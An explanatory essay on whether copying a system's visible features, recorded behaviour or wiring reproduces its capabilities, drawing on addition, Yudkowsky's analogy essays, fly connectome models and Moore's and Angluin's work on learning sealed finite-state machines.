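# Can imitating observable features of a complex system reproduce its capabilities?

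## What can be copied, and what counts as a capability

In engineering and machine learning, imitation means building one system from observations of another, such as birds in flight, a strong chess player's games, decades of weather records or a language model's answers. Makers often imitate a system, rather than design one from scratch, because they don't know how the original works. The copy can sometimes do nearly everything the original can, sometimes none of it, and occasionally more, depending on what the maker copied and how the copy behaves in situations that nobody observed.

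### Feature, behaviour, mechanism

A surface feature is a property that anyone can see without knowing how the system works, such as a bird's beak, which a builder might copy onto a flying machine. Recorded behaviour is a finite set of the system's outputs, with or without the inputs that led to them, such as a log of chess positions with the move the player chose in each, or a file of questions with an expert's answers. The mechanism is the internal process that produces the behaviour. Someone copying a system can sometimes obtain part of its mechanism. For example, a wiring diagram of a brain shows which neurons connect to which, but leaves out much of how each cell responds.

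Addition is a convenient test case because everyone agrees on the right answers and the mechanism is understood. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used it in his essay *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines people who add by instinct, much as everyone sees, without knowing how they do it. Their pocket calculators hold a giant table of sums for numbers up to 100, which experts typed in by hand, so entering 200 + 200 produces an error.

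The people in the story argue about how to do better, and their proposals cover all the kinds of copying above. One wants calculators with as much computing power as a human brain, which copies a surface feature. Others want more recorded behaviour, either by typing in more sums or by building a machine that learns them from the Web. Another proposes to scan every neuron of a brain and simulate the circuitry that adds, which would copy the mechanism. Yudkowsky thinks they are all avoiding the real job, which is to find out what addition is. A shared feature is indeed a poor reason to expect a shared ability, but recorded behaviour is a harder case, and the arithmetic shows why.

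### Two adders that fit one notebook

Suppose an observer watches an expert add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and records 1,000 different problems, chosen at random, with their answers in a notebook. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs, so the notebook covers a tenth of them. One possible copy of the expert just stores the notebook. Given 37 + 45, it looks up that line, and if the line is missing, it can't answer.

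Another copy adds column by column, as children learn to do on paper. It has a table of 200 entries, one for every combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Each entry gives the digit to write and the carry for the next column. The copy starts in the rightmost column with a carry of 0, looks up the entry, writes the digit, moves one column left and repeats. If one number runs out of digits, it uses a zero, and at the end it writes any carry left over. For 82 + 78, it looks up 2, 8 and carry 0, writes 0 and carries 1. Then it looks up 8, 7 and carry 1, writes 6 and carries 1. No columns remain, so it writes the 1, which gives 160. The table is one-fifth the size of the notebook, and the procedure works for numbers of any length because no step depends on length.

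| Sums in the test | Notebook of 1,000 sums | Digit-and-carry table |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 recorded sums | 100% right | 100% right |
| All 10,000 ordered pairs from 0 to 99 | 10% right | 100% right |
| All 10^20 ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits | 1 in 10^17 right | 100% right |

The two copies agree on everything the observer wrote down, so checking them against the notebook cannot tell them apart. Other copies fall between these two. For example, a table that treats 37 + 45 and 45 + 37 as the same question answers about 19% of the two-digit pairs, but it still can't answer any three-digit pairs.

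The notebook is richer than its coverage suggests, though. Every two-digit sum exercises two of the 200 digit-and-carry entries, one per column, and 1,000 random sums will on average exercise all but about one of them. Anyone who already thinks in digits and carries could reconstruct almost the whole rule from that record. What the notebook lacks is the idea of looking for digits and carries at all. (A less varied notebook would be worse: if the observer happened to record only sums with no carrying, at least 145 of the 200 entries would stay blank.)

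### Capability

It would be odd to say that the stored notebook can add. A capability, in the sense that matters for copying, is the ability to produce correct outputs for some kind of input, including inputs nobody observed. Correct performance on inputs absent from the training data is called generalisation, so what a copy can do depends mostly on how far it generalises.

To test a claim of this sort one has to fix a few things. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take two-digit addition as one of their examples. A query is a pair of numbers, and success means that the model's output equals their sum. A model has the capability, on their account, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, since they do not want to settle whether a model is an agent that tries anything. The conditional is there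 for a practical reason: the same model can fail a question in one format and pass it in another. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts a similar idea as a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \ge \tau$$

Here *M* is the model, *q* is a question from a set *Q*, *p* is a phrasing of the request from a set *P*, and *m* is the score. The average score has to stay well above a baseline *τ*, even when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent if the right prompt can bring it out, and absent if it would need further training.

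Under such a definition, whether a system has a capability depends mostly on *Q*. The stored notebook is a perfect adder if the examiner draws questions from it, a bad one over all two-digit pairs, and a hopeless one beyond that. Harding and Sharadin ask that test questions resemble those the system will get in use, which psychologists call ecological validity.

Nobody can test all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so examiners test a sample. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. Entries are tested on 10,000 random pairs held back from training. A perfect score makes a true error rate above about 3 in 10,000 unlikely, but it is little evidence about rare hard cases. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, for example, a single carry starts in the last column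 and travels through all the others, which happens in fewer than one random pair in a billion. The contest therefore adds ten hand-picked edge cases, including long carries.

When a task has few enough possible inputs, one can test them all. *NCPU* (2026) trained small models to add binary numbers and tested fifteen of them on every possible pair. Eleven of the thirteen four-bit adders got all 256 pairs right, and the other two missed one each. The two eight-bit adders missed 7 and 6 pairs out of 65,536. All fifteen can add by any sensible threshold, though four would fail if a perfect score were required.

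Whether a copy understands its task, or is conscious, is a separate question from what it can do. The digit-and-carry table gives 160 for 82 + 78 whether or not it understands addition. The philosophers in Yudkowsky's story insist that calculators are "only simulating addition", and one character cites a "Chinese Calculator", a joke about the philosopher John Searle's argument that someone could follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese.

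### How a model gets from examples to a rule

*The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky's parable, explains the gap between the two adders as the difference between knowing a collection of facts that satisfy a rule and knowing the rule. Getting from the facts to the rule takes induction, which the builder must supply in some form; in machine learning, training supplies it.

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To train it, a programmer feeds in an example, measures the error between the model's output and the recorded answer, and uses an algorithm to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce that error. The programmer repeats this with more examples, often billions of them, but never writes a rule for the task. If the model ends up with one, that is because parameter settings that embody the rule give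 low error on the examples.

This can work for addition. By April 2026 the smallest trained model in Papailiopoulos's contest had 62 parameters and made no mistakes on the test. It could not have memorized the answers, because the test pairs were new to it and 62 parameters at the usual 32 bits each can store fewer than sixty answers of that length. The contest also admits models whose parameters a person sets by hand, and the record for those was 10 parameters. In October *Infinity Machine* (2026) described an AI agent that designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes, for about a dollar. The researcher Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a network built to work step by step would need roughly one unit for the current digit and another for the carry. A hand-set model proves that a design can represent the rule for addition, but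 it takes a trained model to show that examples are enough to learn it.

Larger trained models seem to learn the rule in pieces. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) follows a transformer as it learns five-digit addition, which has 10 billion distinct questions. The error fell separately for each digit of the answer. Within a digit, the model learned to add the two digits before it learned to use the carry, which is roughly what one would expect if it were assembling a digit-and-carry procedure.

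Language models learn from recorded behaviour on a far larger scale, using text that people wrote. They are trained mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and training raises the probability of the one that did. An introductory course page at the University of Illinois describes the training set as roughly all the text on the Internet. That text includes many sums, and a model predicting what follows "82+78=" is answering one of them.

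The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually train AI models. The first and longest stage, pre-training, produces a base model with a wide range of information. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning is not imitation, because a program that checks sums, for example, could reward a model for right answers without ever showing it one.

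Developers went on to do something close to the parable's proposal to learn from the Web, which Yudkowsky had offered as an example of confused thinking. *The world where LLMs are possible* concludes that the parable "aged not so well" as a forecast about artificial intelligence. The distinction between facts and rule still holds, but Yudkowsky underestimated how often a learner can learn the rule from the facts without its builders understanding the rule first.

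A record can also include some of the steps between question and answer, and then it holds part of the mechanism. In an exercise from another University of Illinois course, students train a tiny language model to add in two ways. In one version, the training text goes straight from 82 + 78 to 160. In the other, it first shows that 2 + 8 makes 10, carry 1, and that 8 + 7 + 1 makes 16, carry 1. The extra lines contain the idea that the notebook lacked. How much such steps help depends on the task. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication when trained in the standard way. When the researchers also required it to predict the running sums at each step, its accuracy rose to 99%.

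### Outside the training range

A system that performs well on new inputs of a familiar kind may still fail on unfamiliar kinds. A difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called distribution shift, and its simplest form is longer numbers. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) trained a transformer to add and subtract numbers of at most 12 digits, then tested it on 200 problems at each of several lengths. The model got 98.5%, 99.0% and 92.5% of problems exactly right at three lengths, and none right at three greater lengths, though this was a single training run. It had not just memorized answers, since it solved problems it had never seen, but it had not learned the general digit-and-carry rule either, because that rule works at any length.

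The *NCPU* experiments were more successful. The researchers trained models on binary numbers of two, three, four, five or six bits and tested them on wider ones. The two-bit models got worse as the test numbers grew, but for models trained on three or more bits, accuracy did not depend on how many extra bits the test added. The researchers suspect, though they did not test this directly, that three bits matter because that is the smallest width with a middle column, one that has neighbours on both sides. A model trained only on two-bit sums never sees such a column, though every longer sum contains one.

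## Resemblance, and the detail that learning supplies

People understand addition, so they can tell that the carry matters in an adding machine and the colour of the case doesn't. People who set out to build flying machines or thinking machines began without such knowledge, and some copied whatever they could see of a bird or a brain. Yudkowsky criticized this habit in two 2008 essays, "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" and "Failure By Analogy".

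### Why a shared feature proves little

The reasoning he objects to goes like this:

1. Y does P. (Birds fly.)
2. X shares feature A with Y. (The machine has wings that flap.)
3. Therefore X will do P.

The conclusion does not follow without another premise, that A is what produces P and that X lacks nothing else P requires. But someone who could establish that premise could predict from the feature itself that the machine will fly, even if no bird had ever existed. Yudkowsky therefore suggests testing any design by trying to explain to someone who has never seen the thing it imitates why it will work. A computer chip passes this test. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, but the chip adds because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out.

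Yudkowsky's simplest case is an alchemist who puts lemon glazing on a lump of lead. The glazing makes the lump yellow like gold, but it is still lead. Builders of flapping machines similarly copied a visible feature of birds. The Wright brothers, by contrast, calculated that their plane would fly before it left the ground, and Yudkowsky is fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention birds.

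His main target was artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections, and its design is partly based on nerve cells. Some enthusiasts expected such networks to be intelligent because, like the brain, they were massively parallel and interconnected. Yudkowsky answered that the units resemble biological neurons about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too. He called the approach "science by voodoo doll" and added that nobody should expect a network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another. When commenters accused him of attacking a straw man, he pointed to a project called Artificial Development, which had received millions of dollars.

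An engineer who relies on resemblance also has trouble learning from failure. If a circuit outputs 5 for 2 + 2, its designer can trace the fault to a particular part. But when a network built to resemble the brain turns out not to be intelligent, there is no faulty part to find, because the mistake was expecting the resemblance to produce intelligence.

Yudkowsky made some exceptions. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably expect another log to work. Mathematicians use analogies freely because they can then prove the result without them. Systems with nearly identical internals can also fairly be compared, though a small difference can still make the comparison fail. If two copies of a program receive inputs that differ in a single bit, their outputs may have nothing in common.

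### Evidence, causes and guesses

One commenter on the essays thought that a shared feature must be at least some evidence of further resemblance. Suppose X has a hundred properties and Y is known to have one of them. The commenter argued that by Ockham's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, Y is more likely to have all hundred than any particular irregular list of properties. Another commenter objected that Y has vastly more ways to differ from X than to match it. The first agreed that a perfect match is more probable than any single alternative, but not more probable than all of them together.

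How much evidence a shared feature provides depends on how many things have the feature without having the ability. Bayes' theorem expresses this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid A)}{\Pr(\text{not } P \mid A)} = \frac{\Pr(A \mid P)}{\Pr(A \mid \text{not } P)} \times \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(\text{not } P)}$$

Suppose we know only that an animal species has neurons (A), and we want to know whether it has human-level intelligence (P). Every species with that intelligence has neurons, so the top of the middle fraction is 1. But nearly every other animal species, including earthworms, has neurons too, so the bottom is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The commenter was right that resemblance is evidence, but this particular resemblance is very weak evidence.

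The economist Robin Hanson objected for a different reason. He had been reasoning about the future from patterns in past transitions, and Yudkowsky kept dismissing the patterns as surface similarities. Hanson replied that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be shared causal structure to another, who has abstractions the first one lacks. This reply doesn't challenge Yudkowsky's logic, only the missing premise about whether A is what produces P. People can disagree about that for a long time, since the resemblance doesn't settle it.

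Another commenter cited the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who grades similarities instead of sorting them into surface and deep. Two things may share attributes, such as being yellow. They may also share relations between their parts, or relations between those relations, especially causal ones. Gentner found in experiments that children start by comparing attributes and use relations more as they mature. The lemon glazing shares an attribute with gold, while an aeroplane and a bird share a causal relation, because both stay up by pushing air down with their wings.

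Others defended analogy as a source of guesses. A builder who has noticed that birds flap can reasonably try flapping, as long as they test the machine and don't treat the analogy as a finding. The history of flight gives this view some support. A participant in a 2023 discussion of the essays pointed out that the Wright brothers' central invention, a way to control the plane by twisting its wings, came from birds. Another cited the Montgolfier brothers, whose hot-air balloon flew even though they wrongly thought that smoke, rather than heat, lifted it.

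So a builder can start from a resemblance, or even a false theory, and still build a working machine if they can run enough tests. The Montgolfiers could test only a few balloons, whereas a computer can adjust a neural network and measure the effect millions of times.

### The argument in hindsight

Neural networks became highly capable, although they still share only a few features with brains. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, counts this against Yudkowsky. In an interview, Yudkowsky had described optimists about AI safety as people waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who understand why things are hard. Pope replies that the cynics of machine learning were wrong about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Classical statistical theory had led them to expect that a network with far more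 parameters than it needed would memorise its training data and fail on anything new, but such networks turned out to generalise. Pope quotes the voodoo-doll passage as a sign that Yudkowsky had been one of the cynics.

Pope first introduces the passage as explaining why Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, then narrows this to why he rejected the analogy with the brain as a reason to expect it. Yudkowsky's defenders rely on the same distinction. They read him as saying that the likeness to brains was a bad reason for confidence, even if networks could work for some other reason. One defender observed that if developers had trained GPT-4's network only to play chess, it would not have become competent across many fields. That network would have been just as brain-like, so the training data can account for the difference but the likeness can't.

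The defenders are right about the inference, and Pope provides some evidence. He writes that most of the difference between an image model and a language model is their training data. Training to predict text, which rewards a model for working out what produced the words, contributed far more to language models' capabilities than their resemblance to neurons did.

The rest of the essays is harder to defend. Yudkowsky's remark that a network must be as similar to human brains as they are to one another sounds like a claim about what thinking requires. If he meant it as a condition for capability, it was false, though defenders read it as a condition for trusting an argument from brains. He also wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly", and that you need a concept of lift. Developers of neural networks got very far without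 an equivalent concept for intelligence. They did know a good deal about which designs and training methods had worked before, which put them closer to the Montgolfiers than to the alchemist.

Pope also proposes a resemblance between brains and current AI systems that might have mattered. Both, he says, learn mostly by predicting what they will observe next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning on top. Most of the developers arrived at this without trying to copy the brain, by testing many methods on language and keeping what worked. Pope takes the convergence as a sign that few methods work well. If he is right, brains and AI systems share causal structure of the kind Hanson had in mind, which is quite different from the network's appearance that impressed the enthusiasts of 2008.

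One participant in the 2023 discussion distinguished between enlarging a network that runs a fixed algorithm and letting an optimiser adjust the connections until the network learns new algorithms. This distinction explains much of the dispute. The 2008 argument is strong against anyone who expects intelligence from size and shape alone, but much weaker against the second approach, because the optimiser supplies whatever the resemblance left out.

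### Fixing the structure and training the rest

Builders commonly fix the parts of a structure that they know or can guess and leave the rest as parameters for training to set. This way, they don't need to understand a system completely to do more than copy its looks. For example, once a builder has fixed the procedure for the column-by-column adder, they can fill in nearly all of its table from the notebook of sums.

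To put this in symbols, let *s* be the fixed structure and *θ* the open parameters, and let *L* measure the error on some task or set of data. Training searches for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(s, \theta)$$

Any resemblance to an original comes from the structure *s*. A builder who wants only the capability can accept any settings *θ* that give low error on new inputs, and many different structures may allow such settings. If the copy must work as the original does, the builder has to hope that the structure and the task together leave few settings with low error, and that the original's own settings are among them.

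Neuroscientists can test this on the fruit fly. They have measured a large part of *s*, and they can compare the trained model with recordings from living flies.

### A fly's motion detectors

A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system. To make one, researchers image brain tissue with an electron microscope and trace the neurons and their synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. The diagram doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could supply those values.

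They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by 1,513,231 connections and arranged in 721 repeating columns. In simplified form, the voltage *V* of neuron *i* obeys

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(V_j, 0) + e_i$$

The sum runs over the neurons *j* that connect to *i*. *N* is the number of synapses in the connection, and *σ* is +1 if the connection excites *i* and −1 if it inhibits *i*. Both came from biological measurements. The last term, *e*, is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive. Training determined the time constant *τ*, the resting voltage and the strength *α* of one synapse.

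The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share their time constant and resting voltage, and that all connections between the same two types share one *α*. Ten synapses between two such neurons are therefore twice as strong as five. These assumptions leave the network with only 734 free parameters. Without the wiring diagram, they would have had to estimate well over a million.

The team fed video into the simulated photoreceptors and trained the model to estimate how fast, and in which direction, each part of the picture was moving. A small second network computed these estimates from the neurons' activity. It received only the activity at a single instant, so it could not compare one moment with the next, and the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion. The team never trained the model on recordings of neural activity.

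They repeated the training to get 50 models and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly when a spot gets brighter or darker. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified two groups of cells, T4 and T5, as detectors of moving bright and moving dark edges, and correctly predicted that the cells that send them signals have no preferred direction. But the models also made mistakes. For example, the best group of models got the sign of the response to a brief flash wrong for a cell type called Tm4.

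Next came versions of the model with something missing, to find out how much the wiring and the task had each contributed.

| What the model had | Prefers brightening or darkening | Responds to direction of motion | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on the task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Which neurons connect, and with what sign, but no synapse counts; trained | Accurate | Accurate | Not accurate |
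| Only which cell types connect; trained | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The second row is the most informative. Wiring without training was enough to predict which cells prefer light and which prefer dark. This preference depends mainly on how many inhibitory connections a signal passes through on its way from the eye, which the wiring diagram with its signs records. Detecting motion, however, depends on timing. In the trained models, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from one point in the image and delayed inhibition from a point beside it. An edge moving one way triggers the excitation first, and the cell responds. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so both signals arrive together and largely cancel. The delays depend on parameters that no wiring diagram contains, which the models had to learn by training on the task.

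The models in the bottom row of the table learned the same task but had only a coarse version of the wiring, and they predicted neural activity poorly. This suggests that a loose resemblance is not enough. Distinguishing cell types precisely also mattered. When the researchers merged all 37 excitatory types into one and did much the same with the other types, the predictions became about as poor as those of the untrained model.

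### One wiring diagram, several ways to work

Even with the full wiring and the task, training did not always produce the same model. For one subtype of T4 cell, which in real flies responds to upward motion, the 50 trained models fell into three groups. In one group the cell preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The groups were almost equally good at the task, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. Since the wiring was identical, the differences came entirely from the trained parameters.

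The upward and downward groups used opposite mechanisms. Two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 responds most to light and Mi9 to dark. The upward group reproduced this, while the downward group reversed the two. The correct group had the lowest error, and across all 50 models, those that performed better tended to respond to motion more realistically (a correlation of 0.60). But task performance alone would have given little reason to trust one group over another.

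A much smaller circuit shows how this can happen. Imagine a neuron that excites itself through ten synapses, each of strength *g*. If a brief input raises its activity *x* at time zero, then

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 10\,g\,x, \qquad x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-(1-10g)\,t/\tau}$$

With *g* = 0.05 the activity fades with a time constant of 2*τ*, and with *g* = 0.09 the time constant is 10*τ*. At *g* = 0.1 the activity never fades, so the neuron stores the input indefinitely, and above that value the activity grows without limit. The wiring diagram shows the same ten synapses in every case.

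An experimenter who records the activity as it fades learns the value of (1 − 10*g*)/*τ*, which is enough to predict how long the neuron will hold any later input. The recording doesn't determine *g* and *τ* separately, because a weaker synapse combined with a slower neuron can produce the same curve.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem in "Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks", published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. As *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises it, they concluded that one wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to distinguish between them. This is possible because the neurons in a circuit drive one another, so a wrong value in one place usually has visible effects elsewhere. For example,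 if a researcher keeps only the fly models in which that T4 subtype prefers upward motion, those models are also right about Mi4 and Mi9, although the selection used no recordings from either.

Lappalainen and colleagues also examined when wiring is likely to be enough. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, used each as a stand-in for a brain, and trained a second network given the same connections but not their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when each network had only 10% of its possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. A sparse diagram constrains the second network more, because absent connections leave fewer strengths to be learned. When the second network was also given rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these two conditions,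 since synapse counts indicate the relative strength of some connections but not their absolute strength.

### Simulated flies in 2026

In the 2008 discussion, one participant doubted that researchers had ever reproduced a useful biological function by studying individual neurons in fine detail, without understanding how the function worked at a higher level. Another, more hopeful, pointed to the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate a brain from the neurons up and check each stage against real tissue. Blue Brain became a cautionary tale, but work on flies has since provided better examples.

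Researchers can sometimes infer what a neuron does from its wiring without training a model. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted that certain cells in the fly's visual system, including three types called Dm3, detect the orientation of edges and so help the fly see shapes. He relied largely on geometry, since each Dm3 type runs along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction about Dm3, according to the review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026). Kyllmann and Keesey still consider wiring diagrams necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain, because synapse counts do not directly give the strength of connections and a diagram omits learning, hormones and the animal's current state.

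A simulation can also run on wiring without any training. Philip Shiu and colleagues published one in 2024 of the central brain of an adult fly, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Each synapse's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) is inferred from the chemical its neuron probably releases, because nobody measured it directly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that a sugar taste input activates the model's neurons for feeding, and that the model has a similar pathway for grooming. This fits the result for the untrained visual model. Wiring and signs alone can show a good deal about which neurons excite which, but much less about anything that depends on precise timing.

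Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company, connected this brain model to a simulated body in March 2026. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off dust, walks on and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads the output of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly.

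However, much of the behaviour does not come from the wiring. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body. The simulation uses only a few command neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000, and Eon Systems calls its visual input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The company compares its command neurons to the steering wheel, accelerator and brake of a car. The comparison also describes the simulation's limits, because operating those controls does not show how the engine runs.

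The company had announced that it "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the motion-detection model, said that any random network joined to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

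Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington published *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they connected a network with the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly. They kept the worm network's parameters fixed, placed an ordinary artificial network between the worm network and the fly's body, and trained the artificial network with reinforcement learning until the fly walked. The experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence that the simulated brain is a fly's.

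It is unclear how much the worm's wiring contributed to the sphinx's walking. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, since all the learning took place outside the worm network. The journal's reviewers asked them to run that comparison, and one noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Another reviewer suspected that copying a stretch of walking may simply be an easy task. A third asked how the team would have known that their model was meaningless if they had not designed it that way.

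Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran comparisons of this kind. They built a controller from the wiring of the whole fly brain and gave each neuron trainable numbers for the properties that the wiring doesn't show. They trained it first to imitate an existing controller, an ordinary layered network, and then with reinforcement learning. They trained other networks the same way, including one with the fly's connections shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs but not its partners. The simulated fly's average heading error, in degrees, was as follows:

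| Network | Walking straight at 3 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.57 | 8.29 |
| Shuffled fly wiring | 7.77 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.18 | 13.90 |
| Random wiring | 11.33 | 125.36 |

The network with the fly's wiring gave the best control and learned to imitate the existing controller in fewer steps. This suggests that the wiring suits the body it evolved with. The shuffled and ordinary networks also learned to steer, but less accurately, so resemblance to the fly's wiring helped training but wasn't necessary for steering.

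The finer details of the copy mattered even less. Jin and colleagues treated every neuron that releases glutamate as excitatory, although Kyllmann and Keesey describe several such neurons in the fly as inhibitory. Even a version that gave every connection the same strength did better than all the networks without fly wiring. The motion-detection model, by contrast, needed the right signs (excitatory or inhibitory) to predict which cells prefer light and which prefer dark. Training can apparently compensate for wrong details when the goal is only to make a fly walk, so walking is weak evidence that the details are right.

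## What a record of behaviour does and does not determine

Very different mechanisms can produce the same recorded behaviour, as with the simulated flies. A mechanism is identifiable if the available observations rule out every other candidate. A builder who wants only the capability has to rule out only the candidates that would behave differently from the original system on some input. Even that can take a great deal of observation, for reasons that are easiest to see in machines simple enough to analyse completely.

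### Sealed boxes

Edward Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" describes thought experiments on sealed boxes. A box is always in one of a finite number of states. Pressing a button moves it to a new state, which depends on the old state and the button, and a lamp shows an output that depends only on the current state. The experimenter can press buttons and watch the lamp but can't see the state. The state is therefore a hidden state, a variable that affects behaviour but isn't observed.

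Moore proved that no finite experiment can rule out every machine that behaves differently from the one being tested. Suppose a box has one button, and its lamp has stayed off through 100 presses. The lamp may never light, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 101. More presses wouldn't settle the question, because a longer counter would fit the longer record.

But if the experimenter knows that the box has at most 100 states, the same 100 presses settle the matter. Counting the state it started in, the box has been in a state 101 times, so it has been in at least one of them twice. With only one button, it must go round the same loop for ever after, and the lamp was off all the way round. (A counter that lights the lamp on press 101 needs 102 states.)

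Moore found a similar limit for boxes with several buttons. If two machines have at most *n* states each and some sequence of presses makes their lamps differ, then a sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 presses will do so. We can prove this by sorting the two machines' 2*n* states into groups by what the lamp shows. We then split any group in which the same button leads different members to different groups, and repeat until nothing changes. Each round accounts for one more press and adds at least one group. There are at least two groups at the start and never more than 2*n*, so the splitting ends within 2*n* − 2 rounds. For boxes with three states and two buttons, the limit is four presses. An experimenter who can restart the box therefore needs only 16 runs, one for each sequence of four presses, to learn its complete input-output behaviour. The mechanism may still be uncertain, because a box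 could have two states that behave identically, and no experiment would reveal this.

Knowing the number of states makes a finite experiment sufficient, but the experiment can still be impractically long. For example, a combination lock might have ten digit buttons and a lamp that lights only if someone enters a secret *n*-digit code from a fresh start. The lock needs just *n* + 2 states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to *n*, and one for an attempt that has gone wrong. The lock and a dummy whose lamp never lights respond identically to every wrong code, so each failed trial eliminates only one possible code, and telling the two apart can take up to 10^*n* trials. At one code per second, a six-digit code can take up to eleven and a half days. A twelve-digit code can take up to 32,000 years, although the lock has only 14 states.

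A dummy lock that never opens responds the same way as a real six-digit lock to 999,999 of the million possible codes, but it lacks the real lock's only capability, which is to open for the correct code. An examiner who tried 1,000 codes at random would have a one in a thousand chance of finding the difference.

### Asking instead of watching

In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can do far better if it can ask two types of question. Her algorithm, $L^*$, uses membership queries and equivalence queries. In a membership query about a sealed box, the learner asks whether the lamp is on after a given sequence of presses. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks a teacher whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposal fails.

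Suppose that a box has buttons A and B. Button A does nothing, and the lamp is on whenever the number of B presses so far is a multiple of three. The learner doesn't know this and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds that the lamp is on at the start, on after A and off after B. There must be at least two states.
2. The lamp is also off after BA and BB, so the learner treats these as the same state as B. It proposes a two-state machine whose lamp goes off at the first B and stays off.
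3. The teacher rejects this with the counterexample BBB, after which the lamp is on.
4. One more B therefore lights the lamp after BB, but not after B, so those were different states after all. The learner adds "press B once more" to the checks it makes on every state. It now finds three states, works out where each button leads from each of them, and proposes the correct machine.

In this example, the learner tests eleven sequences and proposes two machines. In general, every counterexample exposes at least one new state, so the learner never needs more proposals than the smallest correct machine has states. According to *L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016), the running time of a slightly later version is polynomial in the size of that machine and grows only with the logarithm of the length of the longest counterexample.

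$L^*$ also learns the combination lock in far fewer than 10^*n* trials, because the teacher does the searching. The learner begins by proposing the dummy, and the teacher has to answer with a counterexample, which can only be the secret code. After that, a six-digit lock takes fewer than a thousand further tests. Real learners seldom have such a teacher and usually compare their proposal with the real system on random inputs, which catches common errors but would almost certainly miss the code.

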